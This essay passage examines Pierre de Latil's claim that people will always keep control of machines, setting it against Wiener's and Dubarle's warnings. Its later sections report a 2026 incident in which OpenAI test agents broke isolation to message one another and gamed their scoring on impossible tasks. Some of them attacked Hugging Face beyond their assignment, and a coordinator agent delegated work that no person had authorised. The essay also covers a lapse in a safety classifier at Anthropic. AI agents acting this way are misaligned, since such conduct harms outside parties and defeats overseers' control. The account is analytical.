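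Lindsey came a little closer to the question in a later paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This is evidence that the model has some limited access to its own states, which counts against the idea that a machine can only be observed from outside. The experiment was not designed to test whether there is anything it is like to have that access.

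De Latil's best defence is to narrow his warning about applying mental words to machines. "Memory" and "reasoning" now have fairly clear meanings when applied to machines, much as de Broglie allowed for "memory" seventy years ago, and avoiding them would only make the experiments harder to describe. The warning still applies to words that imply feeling or awareness, and to any mental word that tempts people to assume the rest of human psychology comes with it.

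De Latil's more hopeful idea, that machines would change the study of people, came true. Carpenter quotes Simone Schall's observation that after the 1950s psychologists treated the computer as the best model of the mind, though de Latil had ranked it low for its rigid programme. Schall adds that the brain turned out not to work like a computer, because its job is to control a body rather than to store and process information. De Latil preferred a mechanical tortoise that looked for its kennel, and might have felt that psychologists had picked the wrong machine.

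## What future did he foresee, and did he fear losing control of it?

De Latil foresaw that factories would run without workers and that humans would keep extending themselves with artificial senses and limbs. He did not fear that machines would come to control people, because he thought people would always supply the programme and set its limits. In the passages Johnson quotes, only weapons seem to have troubled him.

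### Factories, a library and artificial organs

According to Johnson, de Latil's chapter "Vers les usines sans hommes" describes much the same arrangement as Ducrocq's *usine asservie*, a factory run by feedback. Ducrocq also explains why factories had needed people for so long. Older machinery passed each movement through a chain of mechanical parts, and every extra link added some play, so long chains soon lost precision. To get accurate work, manufacturers broke the chain and put a worker at the break to watch the product and correct the machine (pp. 38–40). The worker no longer supplied muscle, and electronics could now do the watching and correcting. Ducrocq thought it demeaning to use a person as a link in a feedback loop, and he expected the practice to end in the second half of the century (p. 77).

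*Vers* means "towards", and Johnson quotes no date by which de Latil expected factories to run without people. The effects on employment came quickly. By 1964 Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, was calling unemployment caused by automation "no longer conjectural". De Latil was right about the direction, since some plants now run for long stretches with nobody on the floor. But such plants are still the exception, and manufacturing still employs very large numbers of people.

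His forecast about the French National Library, made in the *Figaro littéraire* in 1959, has proved more accurate. Carpenter's source for it is a 1960 article by Jacques Lethève in a librarians' bulletin, about whether their profession was in danger of disappearing. A rough calculation, using round figures rather than the library's own, shows how close de Latil came. Ten million volumes of a million characters each, at one byte per character, come to 10 terabytes. Routine compression would reduce that to 5 terabytes or less. A microSD card measures 11 by 15 millimetres, or 1.65 square centimetres, and the largest hold 2 terabytes. Three of them could hold the whole collection and, side by side, would cover just under 5 square centimetres.

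That counts only the words. If each volume had 300 pages and a scan of each page took up 100 kilobytes, the library would need 300 terabytes, or 150 cards, which would cover about two-fifths of a sheet of A4 paper.

De Latil's largest forecast was about the human species, which he thought was in the midst of an "evolution" because of its scientific progress (pp. 316, 320). He divided artificial organs into detectors, which give people passive contact with the world, and machines that act, which give them active contact. He wrote that with each new organ he brought more of the world into his own balanced system and pushed back his limits ("Je recule mes limites").

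Wiener had much the same hope, and was working on such organs himself. He described an artificial hand for a man who has lost his own at the wrist. Most of the muscles that moved the hand remain in his forearm, and they produce small electrical signals when he tenses them. Electrodes pick up the signals, and a circuit amplifies them to drive motors in the hand. Pressure gauges in the fingers can set off vibrators on the skin of the stump, so that he learns to feel with the hand as well as move it. Wiener also included organs that people never had, such as a ship's propeller, which does the work of a dolphin's flukes.

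De Latil welcomed both artificial hands and factories without workers, but his argument against fear does not seem to distinguish between them. A person using an artificial hand is part of the feedback loop, because they feel what the hand is doing and can stop. A factory without workers has no person in that loop, which makes it much harder to stay in charge of.

### Why he was not afraid

On page 314, de Latil dismisses the popular fear that "thinking machines" will subjugate people. According to Johnson, he insists that at each stage of automation people delegate the programme to the machine and define the parameters within which it operates. Johnson paraphrases this passage, so de Latil's own wording may have been more guarded.

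The argument fits his view of the machine as a recorder of thought, since a machine that only repeats people's reasoning has no purposes of its own that could conflict with theirs. But someone could reject that view and still accept the argument about programmes and limits, so the argument deserves a separate test.

The French vocabulary of the time made the fear sound odd, because engineers' usual word for this kind of control, *asservissement*, also means enslavement. De Latil writes of "master mechanisms" and "slave mechanisms" (p. 82). More usefully, Johnson points out that the English word "control" covers two things that French tends to separate, *commande*, which is an order given before the event, and *contrôle*, which normally means checking afterwards.

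De Latil's argument establishes only that people have *commande*. To stay in charge they also need *contrôle*, which means someone must notice when the machine departs from what they wanted and be able to correct it. De Latil understood this about machines, since feedback serves this purpose. By his own standards, people who set a programme and never look at the result are controlling the machine rigidly.

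### "Works of death"

De Latil writes that one always comes back to the same point, that the "miraculous machines" in which cybernetics could develop all its resources seem usable only for *œuvres de mort*, works of death (p. 261). Johnson describes this as a cloud passing momentarily over the book. Elsewhere the French popularisers mention guided missiles and pilotless rockets alongside automatic pilots and factories without workers, and present them simply as facts. Ducrocq explains how a candle flame, a photoelectric cell and a few amplifiers could set off a hydrogen bomb, to show how little energy a command needs (p. 224).

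Wiener was much more troubled. He had worked on automating anti-aircraft guns during the war, but after Hiroshima and Nagasaki he withdrew from any research that might have military uses.

De Latil's remark is consistent with what he says on page 314, because a missile that goes where its owners send it is under control. But it shows how limited that argument is, since even if machines never rebel, people may still be at the mercy of the machines' owners.

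### Dubarle's machine for governing

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, had already described this danger in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing, that would collect information, for instance on production and markets, and combine it with the average psychology of the population and the measures open to the government. It would then work out the most likely outcome and the best decision. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a polemic against rule by machines, reprints his article in full.

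Dubarle based this on game theory, the mathematical study of players whose results depend on one another's choices. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game. Without using violence, it could leave everyone else to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

He did not expect the machine soon, because the rules of human affairs are incomplete and change as people react to results. He cited the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. He thought predictions would be stable only if most people remained unaware of what was happening or willingly left the decisions to a privileged few. The result might be a world state that used deliberate injustice to achieve the statistical happiness of the masses. Such a state would be "worse than hell" for anyone who saw it clearly.

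De Latil's premise that people set the machine's programme also holds in Dubarle's nightmare state. Nearly everyone there is still subject to the machine, because someone else sets its programme.

De Latil may have had some reason in 1953 not to take the prospect too seriously. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, notes that both men belonged to the Cercle d'études cybernétiques, and that Dubarle had become far more cautious by September 1950. Dubarle wrote in the review *Esprit* that the resources for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and there was still time to think about it. Triclot also sees the original article as reflecting French computing, since Couffignal had modelled his calculator on the way an office divides its work.

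In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener quotes Dubarle at length and partly reassures him. Wiener thought the governing machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity by itself. He thought the real danger was that some people would use such machines to increase their control over the rest. Political leaders might also adopt techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. Up to this point, Wiener and de Latil agree that a machine has no ambition to rule anyone.

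### Wiener's warnings

De Latil and Wiener disagree about machines that make decisions. Wiener thought such a machine could do serious harm without any ambition, just by pursuing the goal it had been given. His favourite illustration was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple wish on a magic paw for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where their son works tells them that he has died in an accident and offers them £200 in sympathy. Wiener expected automated machines to carry out their instructions just as literally. A machine programmed to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless someone had included survival in the definition of victory.

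A thermostat shows the same gap on a small scale. Its owner wants a warm room, but the thermostat regulates the temperature at its sensor. If someone leaves a lamp next to the sensor, the heating stays off and the room gets cold, although the thermostat is working perfectly. This is unlikely to do much harm, because the owner soon feels cold and moves the lamp.

Wiener thought this kind of rescue was crucial. People usually get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected, so "the feedback goes through us" and they can turn back in time. If the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they have to foresee everything. He said he would hate to take the first ride in an automatic car unless it had a handle that let him take over. He also thought failsafe devices were not enough, because engineers can only design them for dangers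 they have already recognised.

Learning makes the problem harder. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener distinguishes a constraint, which is built in and cannot change, from a preference, which is only a statistical tendency. If a chess machine can learn and its designers have not built in the rules as constraints, it may turn "without notice" into a machine that does something else entirely. He compares a learning machine to the djinnee that a fisherman lets out of its bottle in the *Arabian Nights*, because neither is obliged to make the decisions that people would have made, or even ones they would accept.

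Wiener's argument directly challenges de Latil, who relied on people to define a machine's limits. Wiener argued that a limit works only if someone has thought of it and designed it so that the machine cannot learn to get around it. But his evidence was little more than fables and a few machines that played games.

### The Hugging Face incident

Better evidence came in July 2026, when the AI company OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, another AI company. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings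 on the same day as METR.

METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so some of their finer counts are estimates. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR says the report points out every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

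Wiener would have recognised what happened. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, so the agents given them could not pass honestly. They looked for other ways to get a passing score, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment. OpenAI had wanted to find out what the agents could do, but the agents pursued the score, much as a thermostat regulates the temperature at its sensor. Unlike a thermostat, they could also look for ways to manipulate the measurement.

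People had supplied the tasks and set the limits, as de Latil required, but the agents still exceeded those limits. The evidence against his claim that people do the delegating at every stage is even stronger. One agent became a coordinator and gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator and that no person had delegated.

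De Latil could fairly point out that this was not subjection, since the agents did not rule anyone and their activity declined after many of their runs ended on 12 July, though METR does not know why so many stopped at once. The incident shows that people can set a machine's task and limits and still lose control of what it does for several days, but not that they are losing control of machines in general.

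One developer's assessment of the wider risk is less alarming, but it gives de Latil only limited support. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous material, which means people had set a limit but failed to check that it was working.

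A low risk may increase. In 1964 Wiener wrote that "human impotence" had so far protected people from the worst effects of their folly, and he expected this protection to weaken as machines improved.

De Latil could still reasonably reply that the people who did the delegating are responsible for all these failures. OpenAI set impossible tasks and failed to keep its agents apart, and Anthropic failed to check its filter. Blaming the machines would excuse both companies. Wiener agreed with de Latil about responsibility. He thought automation attracted people partly because it let them shift responsibility for a dangerous decision onto a device that nobody fully understood. Lucien Kalfon, a French writer on administration, made the same complaint in a 1980 article that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint, calling it an abandonment of freedom to hide behind the machine.

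But responsibility and control are different things. A captain is still responsible for his ship when the rudder breaks, but that doesn't help him steer it. De Latil's reply settles who should answer for the damage, but not whether anyone could have foreseen it or stopped it in time. He also treats "people" as a single group that both gives the orders and lives with the results. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which had supplied no programme and set no limits.
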